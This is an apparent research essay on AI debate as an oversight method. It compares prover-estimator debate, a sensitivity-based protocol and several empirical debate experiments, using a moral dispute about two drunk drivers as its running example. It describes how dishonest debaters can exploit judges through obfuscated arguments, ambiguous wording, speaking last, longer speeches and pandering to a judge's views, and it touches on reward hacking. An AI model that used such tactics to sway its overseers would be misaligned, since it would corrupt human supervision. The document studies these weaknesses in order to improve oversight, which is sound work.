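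Part of the problem is that the prover can break a claim down badly. In one transcript, its first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator had access to the passage but still gave probabilities near 50% at every level. Such a decomposition gives an estimator nothing meaningful to assess.

Guan and Hou blame the failures on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from gradient-based training, and don't think the results refute the protocol. They also call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale. The experiment can't support that claim about scale, because all the models were very small by 2026 standards and struggled even to break down a question. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested. The results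 mostly show that a developer would need a model that can break down questions competently before starting this kind of training.

### Who has to make the case in a moral dispute

In the protocol as written, Alice chooses which answer to defend. People organising a debate on a moral question might make an important change and assign her an answer, since they would probably want to hear both sides.

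Suppose Alice has to argue that the two drunk drivers deserve equal blame. Bob accepts that the drivers were equally drunk and gives the Control Principle a probability of 40%. He doesn't have to explain why results should affect blame, or why they affect it for the drunk driver and not for Williams's blameless lorry driver. If Alice argues the other side, Bob can doubt that results add to blame without accepting Zimmerman's view that a drunk whose car won't start is as blameworthy as a killer. Every serious position on moral luck has an awkward consequence, and in an ordinary debate each side has to defend its own. In prover-estimator debate, the awkward consequences of the alternative to Alice's position come up only if she can build them into her subclaims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges that the protocol lacks the exchange of argument and counterargument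 in the original debate proposal.

Doubt also hurts a long case more than a short one if every step has to hold. If Bob understates the probability of each step by only 0.05, he can reduce the probability of the conclusion by 0.25 in a five-step case, but by only 0.10 in a two-step case. Alice can try to avoid this by resting her conclusion on several separate lines of support. The "yes" side might cite Nagel's examples of the driver who swerves onto the sidewalk and the baby in the bath, along with several similar cases, and claim that most of them show that results affect blame.

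But those cases may all rest on the same reaction to bad outcomes, and if hindsight produces that reaction, they all fail as evidence. Bob can then treat his doubts about them as correlated, as he did with the 99 subclaims, and he may be right to. Similarly, a moral philosopher's ten thought experiments may all rest on one intuition. When Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed independent evidence as a route to stability, they asked whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence for a claim were independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the more general criticism that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

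Another difficulty is that the human judge at the end may be systematically biased. Charlie Steiner raised this in a comment on the post, noting that Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one people will judge. Suppose people who compare the two drivers would call them equally negligent, but people who see only one would call the driver who killed a child extremely negligent and the other slightly careless. Bob gives a low probability to the claim that the driver who killed the child was more negligent, and Alice splits it into one subclaim about each driver. Steiner thought Bob would lose either way, because he would contradict his earlier probability if he predicted the judges' answers, and the judges would contradict him if he didn't. Irving replied that systematic bias can spoil the answer even if people judge every branch of the argument, but that it may still be possible to find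 protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error.

### Running the debate twice with the sides exchanged

The organisers could reduce the burden by running two debates, with a different side as the prover in each. Suppose ρ is 1.5 and there are three splits, so the guaranteed payoff for a right and stable case is about 0.20. If the "yes" prover earns 0.20 and the "no" prover earns almost nothing, the judges have accepted a robust case for "yes" and found none for "no". If both earn little, the question may seem unsettled.

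Bob's opening estimates provide a check on that conclusion. The two answers exclude each other, so his probabilities for them should add up to 100%. If he gives "yes" 75% in both debates, and Alice can't improve on that, the "yes" prover earns about 0.15 and the "no" prover 0.05. If he gives each prover's answer 50%, both earn 0.10, and his uncertainty is at least consistent. But if he gives "yes" only 30% when Alice has to defend it, and "no" only 20% when she has to defend that, his probabilities add up to only 50%, because he has been doubting whichever answer she defends.

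If the organisers assigned Alice's side at random after the estimator gave his opening estimate, he would gain nothing on average by shading it. He could still doubt her subclaims, because by then he would know which side she was on. The theorem covers neither this change nor the exchange of sides, since it assumes that an honest prover is free to give the right answer.

Swapping sides also won't make the two debates equal if the prover already has a view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. A model that believes in the Control Principle may build a good case for equal blame and a poor one against it. The second prover's low payoff would then reflect the model's opinion as much as the strength of the position.

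Two low payoffs can have several causes, even when the estimates are consistent. The judges may disagree about the crucial premise. There may be a right answer whose only known argument is fragile, or a robust argument that the prover failed to find. "Not settled" is a good description of only the first case.

An unanswered research question usually calls for more work, but a court has to sentence the two drivers anyway. If it responds to "not settled" by following existing law, which punishes the driver who killed a child more severely, the "yes" side gets the result it wanted without having won either debate.

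## Checking whether an argument hangs on a few weak points

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs good probability estimates to beat a false argument, and he can undermine a fragile true one by doubting each step a little. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Alice must answer every subclaim herself and Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. He works out how easily mistakes in her answers could overturn her conclusion. If the conclusion is too fragile, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of her answers at random, and the debate continues on that answer.

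### Committing to every answer

Before the debate, all parties agree on a simple rule for combining answers to subclaims, and the organisers set a limit on ρ, which measures how much small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each of them. If her answers don't imply her main answer under the agreed rule, she loses.
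3. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using weights that come out of the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to it by splitting it in turn.
5. After d splits, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches the person's, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that does research in social science. Alice defends the agent's claim that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 60 papers and Alice says 40 qualify. If the claim is false, at least 10 of those 40 must be bad, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one at random, even if he knows nothing about statistics.

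If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 qualify, a single bad one among the 50 would overturn her majority. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and to be certain he would have to check all 50.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Bob calculates a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many bits of an input a program must look up to work out an answer. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit it to two papers that introduced it independently that year.

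A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Suppose she decides whether a drug works by the majority of seven studies, and says that five of them show it does. Reversing her answers on any two of those five would leave only three in favour, so each of the ten possible pairs is a sensitive set. Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive sets that share no subclaims. Here it is two, because two separate pairs use four of the five studies and leave only one.

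The fractional version allows parts of sets. If each of the ten pairs gets a weight of 1/4, each study is in four pairs and is used exactly once in total. The weights add up to 2.5, which is the fractional block sensitivity. In general, it is the solution to this linear program, where w_B is the weight of a sensitive set B:

- maximise the sum of w_B over all sensitive sets;
- keep every w_B at 0 or above;
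- for each subclaim, keep the total weight of the sets that contain it at 1 or below.

Bob finds his weights by solving a companion problem. He gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of 0 or more, making the total as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive set still add up to at least 1. By a standard theorem, this smallest total equals the largest total in the first problem. With the seven studies, he gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the five that Alice counts in her favour and 0 to the other two. The total is again 2.5, so he draws each of the five with probability 1/5.

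The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that this number equals ρ. The seven studies illustrate why. Suppose all of Alice's answers are right, but an estimator gives each of the ten pairs a 1% chance of being the pair she got wrong. Each study is in four pairs, so the estimator gives a 4% chance that her answer about it is wrong and a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong. Its error about the conclusion is therefore 2.5 times its error about any one study, and no other way of spreading the doubt gives a higher ratio.

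| Alice's answers | Mistakes needed to overturn her conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 studies of 60 in favour, majority decides | 10 of the 40 | 4 |
| 50 studies of 99 in favour, majority decides | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| All q premises true, and all are necessary | 1 of the q | q |

ρ depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If she says that a chain of ten necessary premises fails because the fourth is false, ρ is 1, because only her answer about the fourth premise matters. Attacking a chain is therefore much cheaper than defending it. ρ is also 1 if she offers two arguments, each sufficient alone, and says that both are sound. Her conclusion could be false only if both were unsound, so Bob can check either one.

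### How often Bob catches a false claim

If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive set, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That set has weight at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob draws one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. She then has to defend that false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

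With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, a liar may lose only one debate in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to expose a false claim. The organisers need about 191 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a liar lose, since (63/64)¹⁹¹ ≈ 0.05. That means 191 judgements, whereas the complete argument would contain 216,000 final claims if each split had 60 subclaims.

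This assumes that people never make random mistakes. In the theory, each question has one fixed human answer, and any error people make consistently counts as the right answer. But if 1% of judgements were wrong by accident, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 runs about 85% of the time. The organisers would have to allow her some losses and still distinguish an honest debater who loses 1% of runs from a liar who may lose only about 2.5%. That would take more runs, or several people judging each final claim.

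### What improves on prover-estimator debate

The new guarantee applies to each question, not just on average over many. A false moral claim is at least as likely to be caught as a false claim about statistics, as long as the rule for combining answers is right.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to adapt to Alice's strategy, because his weights depend only on the rule and the answers he is given. Li and colleagues report no experiments. Under their rules, small models like those Guan and Hou trained wouldn't have to estimate probabilities, but they would still have to break claims down well.

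Obfuscated arguments are much less effective here, because Bob no longer has to find the error. If Alice hides one error among ten necessary subclaims, ρ is 10, and under a limit of 4 Bob can reject the argument for its structure alone. But he would also reject a sound argument with the same structure, so Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies to this protocol too.

### A limit on any black-box protocol

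Li and colleagues prove a minimum number of human answers that any protocol needs to check a fragile argument, if it treats human judgement as a black box, like the oracle in doubly-efficient debate. Suppose an argument has three levels, ρ is at least 4 at every split, and the human is asked a different question for each final claim. Any method that gets the conclusion right 95% of the time, whatever the human answers are, must then look up at least 0.9 × 4³ ≈ 58 of them. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and they can both see the whole argument. The new protocol's 191 runs are about three times that minimum.

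Doubly-efficient debate does not break this limit, even though its judge rules on only one step. The limit counts the human answers that Bob looks up or predicts as well as those the judge asks for, and Bob has to go through the whole argument to find the bad step.

An honest Bob only does a calculation and draws at random, so the protocol may not need a second AI system. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without one, objecting that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. In their main setting, a single system proves its answer to a judge, who spot-checks some of the human judgements the answer relies on. This works if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of those judgements wrong. If it would hold with 5% of them wrong, ρ is at most about 20. Unlike Li and colleagues' protocol, theirs requires the whole calculation to be set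 out at the start. When one wrong judgement could change the result, the judge may have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that repetition could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against random mistakes but not against lies about a single premise. In one sense it makes an argument more fragile, because a liar can change the result by misreporting a smaller share of the answers. Suppose an argument needs three premises and one of them is false. If one person judges each premise, the liar must misreport one of three answers (33%) to get the false premise accepted. If five people judge each premise, the liar must misreport three of 15 (20%).

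Their other method requires the source of answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of formula, so that the judge needs to look up only one answer. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has such a formula for moral judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, though they leave open whether a weaker assumption about it would help.

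### Three arguments about the drivers

A debater can argue about the two drunk drivers in at least three ways. One is for the "yes" side to rest its whole case on the single claim that killing the child makes that driver deserve more blame, in which case ρ is 1.

The "no" side can offer a chain of three premises: the drivers made the same choice and drove equally badly; neither controlled whether a child would be in the road; and people who differ only in what they didn't control deserve the same blame. All three are necessary, so ρ is 3.

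Or the "no" side can collect separate considerations and let the majority decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck supplies enough for a list of seven. Alice says that five of them favour equal blame:

- People who compare careless agents side by side mostly blame them equally, as Kneer and Machery found.
- We judge whether a basketball coach chose well by the odds she faced, whatever the result (Enoch's example).
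- Norvin Richards argues that we use results as evidence of what people intended and how committed they were. With the drivers we already know that they were equally reckless, so the result has nothing to add.
- Susan Wolf describes a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what one is to blame for. We may expect this of the driver who killed the child and mistake it for greater blame.
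- Matt Talbert considers two assassins who shoot the same victim. Theories of causation disagree about whether each contributes more to the death when either shot would have killed or when both were needed. Changing one's theory of causation doesn't seem to change how blameworthy the assassins are, so Talbert concludes that results don't affect the degree of blame.

She concedes that two points favour the other side: Michael Moore's point that people feel more resentment towards those who cause harm, and the awkward conclusion that a drunk whose car won't start is as blameworthy as a killer. Two of her five would have to fail before she lost her majority, so ρ is 5/2, or 2.5.

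With only one split, the protocol doesn't reduce the judge's work on these arguments. A judge could be certain of Alice's majority after checking four of her five considerations, but would need six runs with random draws to be 95% sure. The protocol does reduce the work in deeper arguments, so the figures below assume that each case continues in the same form for three levels.

| Case | ρ | Final claims in the whole argument | Chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 95% chance |
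|---|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Three necessary premises | 3 | 27 | at least 3.7% | 80 |
| Five considerations of seven | 2.5 | 343 | at least 6.4% | 46 |

Random runs save the most work on the cumulative case. Its full argument is more than twelve times as large as the chain's, but it needs little more than half as many runs. They save no work on the chain, because checking each of its 27 final claims once would take less work than 80 random runs and would leave no doubt. The single claim still takes the least work to check.

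This burden falls on the organisers, not the debater. If they allow a ρ of 3 and provide enough runs, an honest Alice wins with the chain as reliably as she would with a single claim. Complexity makes her lose only if she exceeds the limit, and she can sometimes avoid that by regrouping her points. For example, she can present a chain of nine necessary points, which has a ρ of 9, as three groups of three. Each split then has a ρ of 3, but the debate needs an extra level, which brings the burden back, since 3² is 9.

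The agreed rule for the chain must also give the right answer to the main question whenever the answers to the subclaims are right, including when a subclaim is false. But if the Control Principle is false, the drivers might still deserve equal blame for some other reason. So when Alice loses with her chain, the judge learns that one argument for equal blame failed, not that the drivers deserve different blame.

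Li and colleagues defend the limit on ρ by arguing that people should distrust a conclusion that depends delicately on many fuzzy judgements. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the same argument, and suggests that computers could check delicate mathematical proofs while debate handles conclusions that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. The chain about the drivers fits neither category, because it is built like a proof but a computer can't check the Control Principle.

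*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, also contrasts chains of the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X" with collections of independent perspectives that are weighed together. It cites an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for having one's body frozen after death, which multiplies the probabilities of ten propositions that Hanson considered 50–80% likely. If one of them is close to impossible, the calculation is worthless. GiveWell therefore prefers to make decisions by weighing several perspectives.

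It also argues that chains are better at producing new insights, because they can lead to conclusions that conventional opinion would otherwise outweigh. Zimmerman reached such a conclusion about the drunk whose car won't start by applying one principle consistently. Counting up considerations, including ordinary reactions, would probably lead to rejecting it. A protocol that makes chains hard to check therefore also makes it harder for an unpopular moral view to win, whether or not the view is correct.

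### Whether moral considerations can be counted

The cumulative case has a low ρ because its rule gives each of seven considerations one vote. Researchers can at least argue about what counts as one study of a drug, but moral considerations have no obvious unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kneer and Machery's results support a version of Richards's argument, since people seem to infer from a bad result that someone was negligent. If the results and the argument count as one consideration, Alice has four out of six. She would then lose her majority after one mistake, and ρ would rise from 2.5 to 4.

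She could also split each of her five points into three, which would give her 15 of 17 considerations and lower ρ to about 2.1. The "yes" side could respond by splitting its two points into 16. The philosophers Maguire and Snedegar note that distinct reasons can overlap and so add no separate weight, and they propose counting only "load-bearing" reasons. That is the right instruction for Alice, but to apply it the judge would have to decide which considerations are independent, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

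Overlap harms Bob less. If all five of Alice's points rest on one mistaken intuition, and a judge would see the mistake in each, whichever point is drawn will expose it. The danger is that the count gives the wrong answer because it includes the same thought several times.

Votes could have different weights. If one consideration outweighs all the others together, ρ falls to 1, because nothing else can change the result. But weights don't always add up. *Nair on adding up reasons* summarises Nair's view that two equally strong reasons can together be twice as strong as one, only as strong, or even weaker. Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that adding weights can't account both for cases where either of two factors is enough to make an act obligatory and for cases where both are needed. Blame may be a case of the second kind, if a death adds to it only when combined with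 recklessness.

None of this rules out the protocol, which accepts any clear rule, including "both of these" and "at least one of these". But everyone must agree on the rule beforehand, and in moral disputes people often disagree about the rule itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* treats even the comparison of reasons to objects on a scale as an open question. Someone who holds the Control Principle without exceptions can't accept a majority vote about the drivers, because they think the principle settles the matter alone. Giving it one vote in seven assumes that it is false, or at least that it can be outvoted.

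The organisers could run the debate under several rules, for instance once with a majority vote and once with the Control Principle deciding alone. If equal blame wins both times, the choice between those two rules doesn't matter. If it wins only once, the debaters have to argue about which rule is right, and they need another agreed rule to settle that.

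## Changing the length, order and roles of a debate

Few researchers have tested the protocols that depend on decompositions, probabilities or an agreed rule. Most have run debates closer to ordinary ones, in which two sides write a few short speeches and the judge reads them all. They have varied simpler things, such as how much the debaters may write, whether the judge can ask questions, who speaks last and who chooses the sides. Each change could remove an unearned advantage that lets an easy case beat a hard one.

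Much of this work uses QuALITY, the set of reading questions Guan and Hou used to train their small models. The debaters have read the story, and the judge hasn't or has only skimmed it. The experimenters can check the verdict against a known answer.

### More words and more rounds

A longer debate should help a debater who loses because some steps or replies don't fit. The earliest tests were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate. Neither side can correct a misleading claim when each speaks only once, so the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments.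 Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result without fixing the number of rounds. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In a consultancy, a single debater argued for an answer that was right half the time. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

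The open-ended length may have helped, because a debater who may face another round has a reason not to lie in this one. But Michael and colleagues also let judges ask questions, and they showed judges only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. Parrish and colleagues had given judges 90 seconds with the whole story. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Judges' mistakes are clearer evidence about length. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the point that had persuaded them. They had a reason to stop early, because their score was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A penalty like this puts the side that needs more rounds at a disadvantage. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one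 more round after the first and after any change of mind.

Experiments with AI debaters have mostly found no benefit from extra rounds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated QuALITY questions for three rounds, with at most 150 words in each speech. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no debate. When AI models judged debates of up to six rounds, they were most accurate after one or two. The accuracy of a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, fell significantly after the second round, which suggests the wrong side became more persuasive as the debate went on.

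Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared one-round debates with three-round debates on nine sets of questions, including mathematics and logic, and found no significant difference (*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, 2024). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

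One reason may be that judges make poor use of what they have already read. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic puzzles and traced 11 of them to the judge's errors in logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, and another round would not have helped a judge who had missed it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticised it. With three of the five pairings of debater and judge, the criticism improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Removing every speech after the criticism left 94–99% of those verdicts unchanged. With the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting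 wrong solutions, and debate didn't help, with or without the later speeches.

Extra speeches may help a weak judge more than a strong one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training in which an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Letting the first debater answer its critic did not help in preliminary runs with the usual judge. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the reply improved the judge's verdicts and the trained model's accuracy. That model became almost as accurate as one trained with the usual judge and no reply.

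None of this shows that tight limits are harmless to a long argument. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges can answer many QuALITY questions after the opening speeches, perhaps because a well-chosen quotation settles them. The argument for blaming the two drunk drivers equally needs several connected steps, which a quotation can't replace.

### Questions from the judge

A judge who can ask questions could find out what an ambiguous word means or ask a debater to explain a step again. That should help a side that is losing only because the judge can't follow it. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate with and without such questions. AI judges did worse when a model questioned the debaters. In preliminary runs, Elasky and colleagues found that questions had no significant effect.

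Letting judges ask questions may be more useful when a dispute depends on the meaning of words. Kenton and colleagues looked at 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trip up language models. In six of them, the test question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had interpreted it in a way that supported its answer. Kenton and colleagues had dropped the option for judges to ask questions after Khan's results, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking one would have exposed the trick.

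A judge in the debate about the two drivers could ask the "yes" debater which sense of "blameworthy" it means. But this debater has read the whole debate, unlike a copy in cross-examination, so it can choose the safer answer.

Debaters also learn what the judge is thinking from the judge's questions. Michael and colleagues showed debaters the judge's probabilities after every round, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave human judges a turn to speak in each of three rounds. Knowing the judge's thinking helps debaters address doubts about what happened in a story, but in a debate about blame it also helps them appeal to the judge's existing moral views.

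### Quotations the judge can trust

A dishonest debater can invent a simple story in one sentence that an honest debater may need a paragraph to refute. Verified quotations are meant to remove this advantage. Software checks whether each quotation appears word for word in the source and marks it accordingly for the judge.

Khan and colleagues tried debates with only quotations, only arguments, and both. AI judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations and least accurate when they saw only arguments, because the dishonest debater could then lie more easily. Adding arguments to quotations therefore helped the wrong side on balance, at least with these judges. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway because people find such debates more natural to read. The team expects useful debates in other fields to need an equivalent of quotations, such as experimental data in physics.

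The dispute about the drivers has no equivalent source. A debater can quote Nagel accurately, but the mark would show only that Nagel wrote the sentence. Verification might even strengthen the shorter case, because an accident report can confirm that one driver killed a child, while no document can confirm the Control Principle. The judge would see a mark beside one side's main point but not the other's.

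### Letting a debater choose its side

When experimenters assign the sides, somebody has to defend the wrong answer, which may be the easier one to argue for. If debaters can choose their sides, nobody may end up defending it.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly and the other has to oppose it. The first debater's answer was right for 88% of questions about a text, 84% of other written questions and 71% of questions with images. Judges were much more likely to notice a wrong answer than in a consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer it has chosen, but somewhat less likely to accept a right one.

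Elasky and colleagues went further and let the critic agree with the proposer. Where this helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. The proposer's and critic's roles are as unequal as the prover's and estimator's, whereas OpenAI's experiments gave both debaters the same tasks.

On a moral question, letting the critic choose its side could leave the other side unheard. If both models believe that the two drivers deserve equal blame, a critic that is allowed to agree will not tell the judge about Moore's argument from resentment and guilt. The judge could also mistake the models' agreement for independent support, even though they had similar training.

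Most of these experiments avoided moral questions. Kenton and colleagues used every subject in a large set of exam questions except business ethics. They left it out, as Khan and colleagues had, because it lacked clearly right and wrong answers.

### An experiment on moral questions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, chose questions without agreed answers. They started with 300, of which 200 came from a collection of moral choices of varying difficulty, 50 were moral and causal scenarios from cognitive science papers, and 50 were contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. In one scenario, a scientist has to decide whether to continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

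GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times. Carro and colleagues treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

This step probably removed many of the hardest questions. Those that remained include whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, and whether to mock the height of someone who can't reach a shelf in a shop. Few people would find these as difficult as the question about the drivers.

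Every pair of models debated each of the 145 questions, with three speeches of about 200 words per side. A fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. Carro and colleagues ran the debates in two formats:

- **Simultaneous:** Both models wrote each speech without seeing what the other was writing for that round. Each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate twice, with the order of the speeches reversed the second time.
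- **Alternating:** The second speaker read the first speaker's latest speech before replying. The first speaker chose a side, and the second had to take the other. Each pair then debated the question again with the other model choosing and speaking first.

### The advantage of speaking second

Alternating speeches give the second speaker one more chance to reply, and nobody can answer its last speech. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates. Each pairing had 290 debates, so a significant result at the usual 5% level takes at least 163 wins, or 56%. The second speaker's share in those five pairings was probably higher than that, because the results were far outside the range expected by chance.

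Order may not explain all of this. Before choosing a side, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own beliefs, such as a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side they expected the described judge to prefer, which left the second speaker defending what the first speaker believed. But the real judge had no such character and was instructed to be objective. Having each model speak first once evens out differences in skill, but the first speaker still often argues against its own beliefs.

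The switching is also a problem for any protocol that lets debaters choose which side to argue. If two debaters knew that a judge cared strongly about punishing harm, both might want to argue that the driver who killed the child deserves more blame.

Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and alternating speeches in how often judges were right, but that measure can miss a bias toward whoever speaks second. Suppose the right answer wins 80% of debates when its defender speaks second and 70% when its defender speaks first. If each order is equally common, judges are right 75% of the time, as they might be with no bias. The bias can still decide a single debate about the drivers.

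Simultaneous speeches are an easy way to avoid the problem, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used them for this reason. It also required each debater to keep to one general position throughout, so a debater defending a false claim could not use ambiguous wording to drift towards the true one.

### Arguing for what a model believes

In the simultaneous debates, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Skill also mattered, with o3 winning 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Organisers can avoid that difference in skill by using copies of one model on both sides, but the copy arguing against its own belief may still be less persuasive.

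Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. In the simultaneous debates, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on average gave the same answer in 84.5% of its verdicts on a given question, regardless of which models debated and which sides they took. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own views probably played a large part. If models learn similar moral views in training, a debater that argues for its own belief will usually be arguing for the judge's as well. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because nobody measured the judge's beliefs beforehand.

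*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied persuasion in conversation and found a related pattern with human listeners. Arguing for the truth helped AI models less than it helped human persuaders. Among listeners who were unsure of their answer, the models were equally persuasive for true and false claims. The study raises the possibility that models are simply more persuasive when they argue for positions they are biased towards.

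Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it, without knowing which was which. It more often chose the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. On average, the models' arguments were therefore rated better for the positions with which they won less often.

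Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may resemble lying, which takes people more effort than telling the truth and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. They are unsure whether this applies to AI systems. Their results would also fit a judge that mostly voted for its own opinion, however well the other side argued.

No humans judged these debates, so the results don't show whether the last word would sway people as much as it swayed Claude 3.5 Haiku, or whether people would reward the more elaborate arguments.

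### More room for the longer case

None of these experiments gave one side more words or more preparation time because its case took longer to make. The case for blaming the drivers equally has five steps and four replies to objections. If each takes 40 words, the whole case takes 360. The experiments would have given it this much room:

| Experiment | Limit for each side | Most words per side |
|---|---|---|
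| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 3 speeches of 100 words | 300 |
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters a speech, 2.7 rounds on average | about 340 |
| Khan and colleagues | 3 speeches of 150 words | 450 |
| Kenton and colleagues | 3 speeches of 150 words | 450 |
| Carro and colleagues | 3 speeches of about 200 words | about 600 |

Equal word limits can burden one side more than the other. With 300 words each, the "no" debater would have to leave out two of the nine points and could not attack the other side's case. The "yes" debater could say "one of them killed a child" and have more than 290 words left for objections.

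The organisers could give the "no" side 600 words and the "yes" side 300, but the closest experiment suggests that the "no" side might then win because of the extra length. Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and had them compete. The longer the arguments, the more often GPT-4-Turbo chose them, even when they were worse. In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues therefore rejected any speech with fewer than 70 or more than 150 words. Human judges may react differently, since a long speech can also bore them.

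An AI debater could prepare more by writing more drafts. Khan and colleagues had some models write up to 32 versions of a speech and submit the one that another model found most persuasive. Debaters with more drafts to choose from generally won more often, although GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16. When both sides were copies of the same well-prepared debater, judges became more accurate. Extra preparation therefore seems to help judges find the truth when both sides get it, though it gives an advantage to a side that gets it alone. Kenton and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between one draft and four.

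Needing more time can also be a sign of dishonesty. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech. The researchers hid each speech until both were ready, so that judges couldn't use the delay as a clue. As an example of unequal preparation, they cite critics' complaint that prosecutors in American criminal trials have more money than the defence and better access to forensic laboratories and the crime scene.

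### Who decides which case is longer

Whoever sets unequal limits has to decide what each side needs to say. The "yes" side has a long case too, so giving the "no" side more words assumes that the "yes" side will rely on its shortest argument. Organisers may also disagree about which points are necessary. Someone who accepts the Control Principle may regard all nine points as essential, but half of them may look like excuses to someone who rejects it.

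The organisers could avoid this judgement by asking each side how many words it needs and giving both the larger number. The "yes" side could stop early, but if judges favour longer speeches, it would have a reason to use all its words, which would give the judge more to read.

Designers could also give each side extra words to answer objections. If each objection earned the other side 50 words, four one-line objections from the "yes" side would give the "no" side 200 extra words to reply. The rule is the same for both sides and compensates for objections often taking less space than answers. But debaters could argue about whether a sentence contains one objection or three, and they could make vague claims on purpose to attract objections and earn more words.

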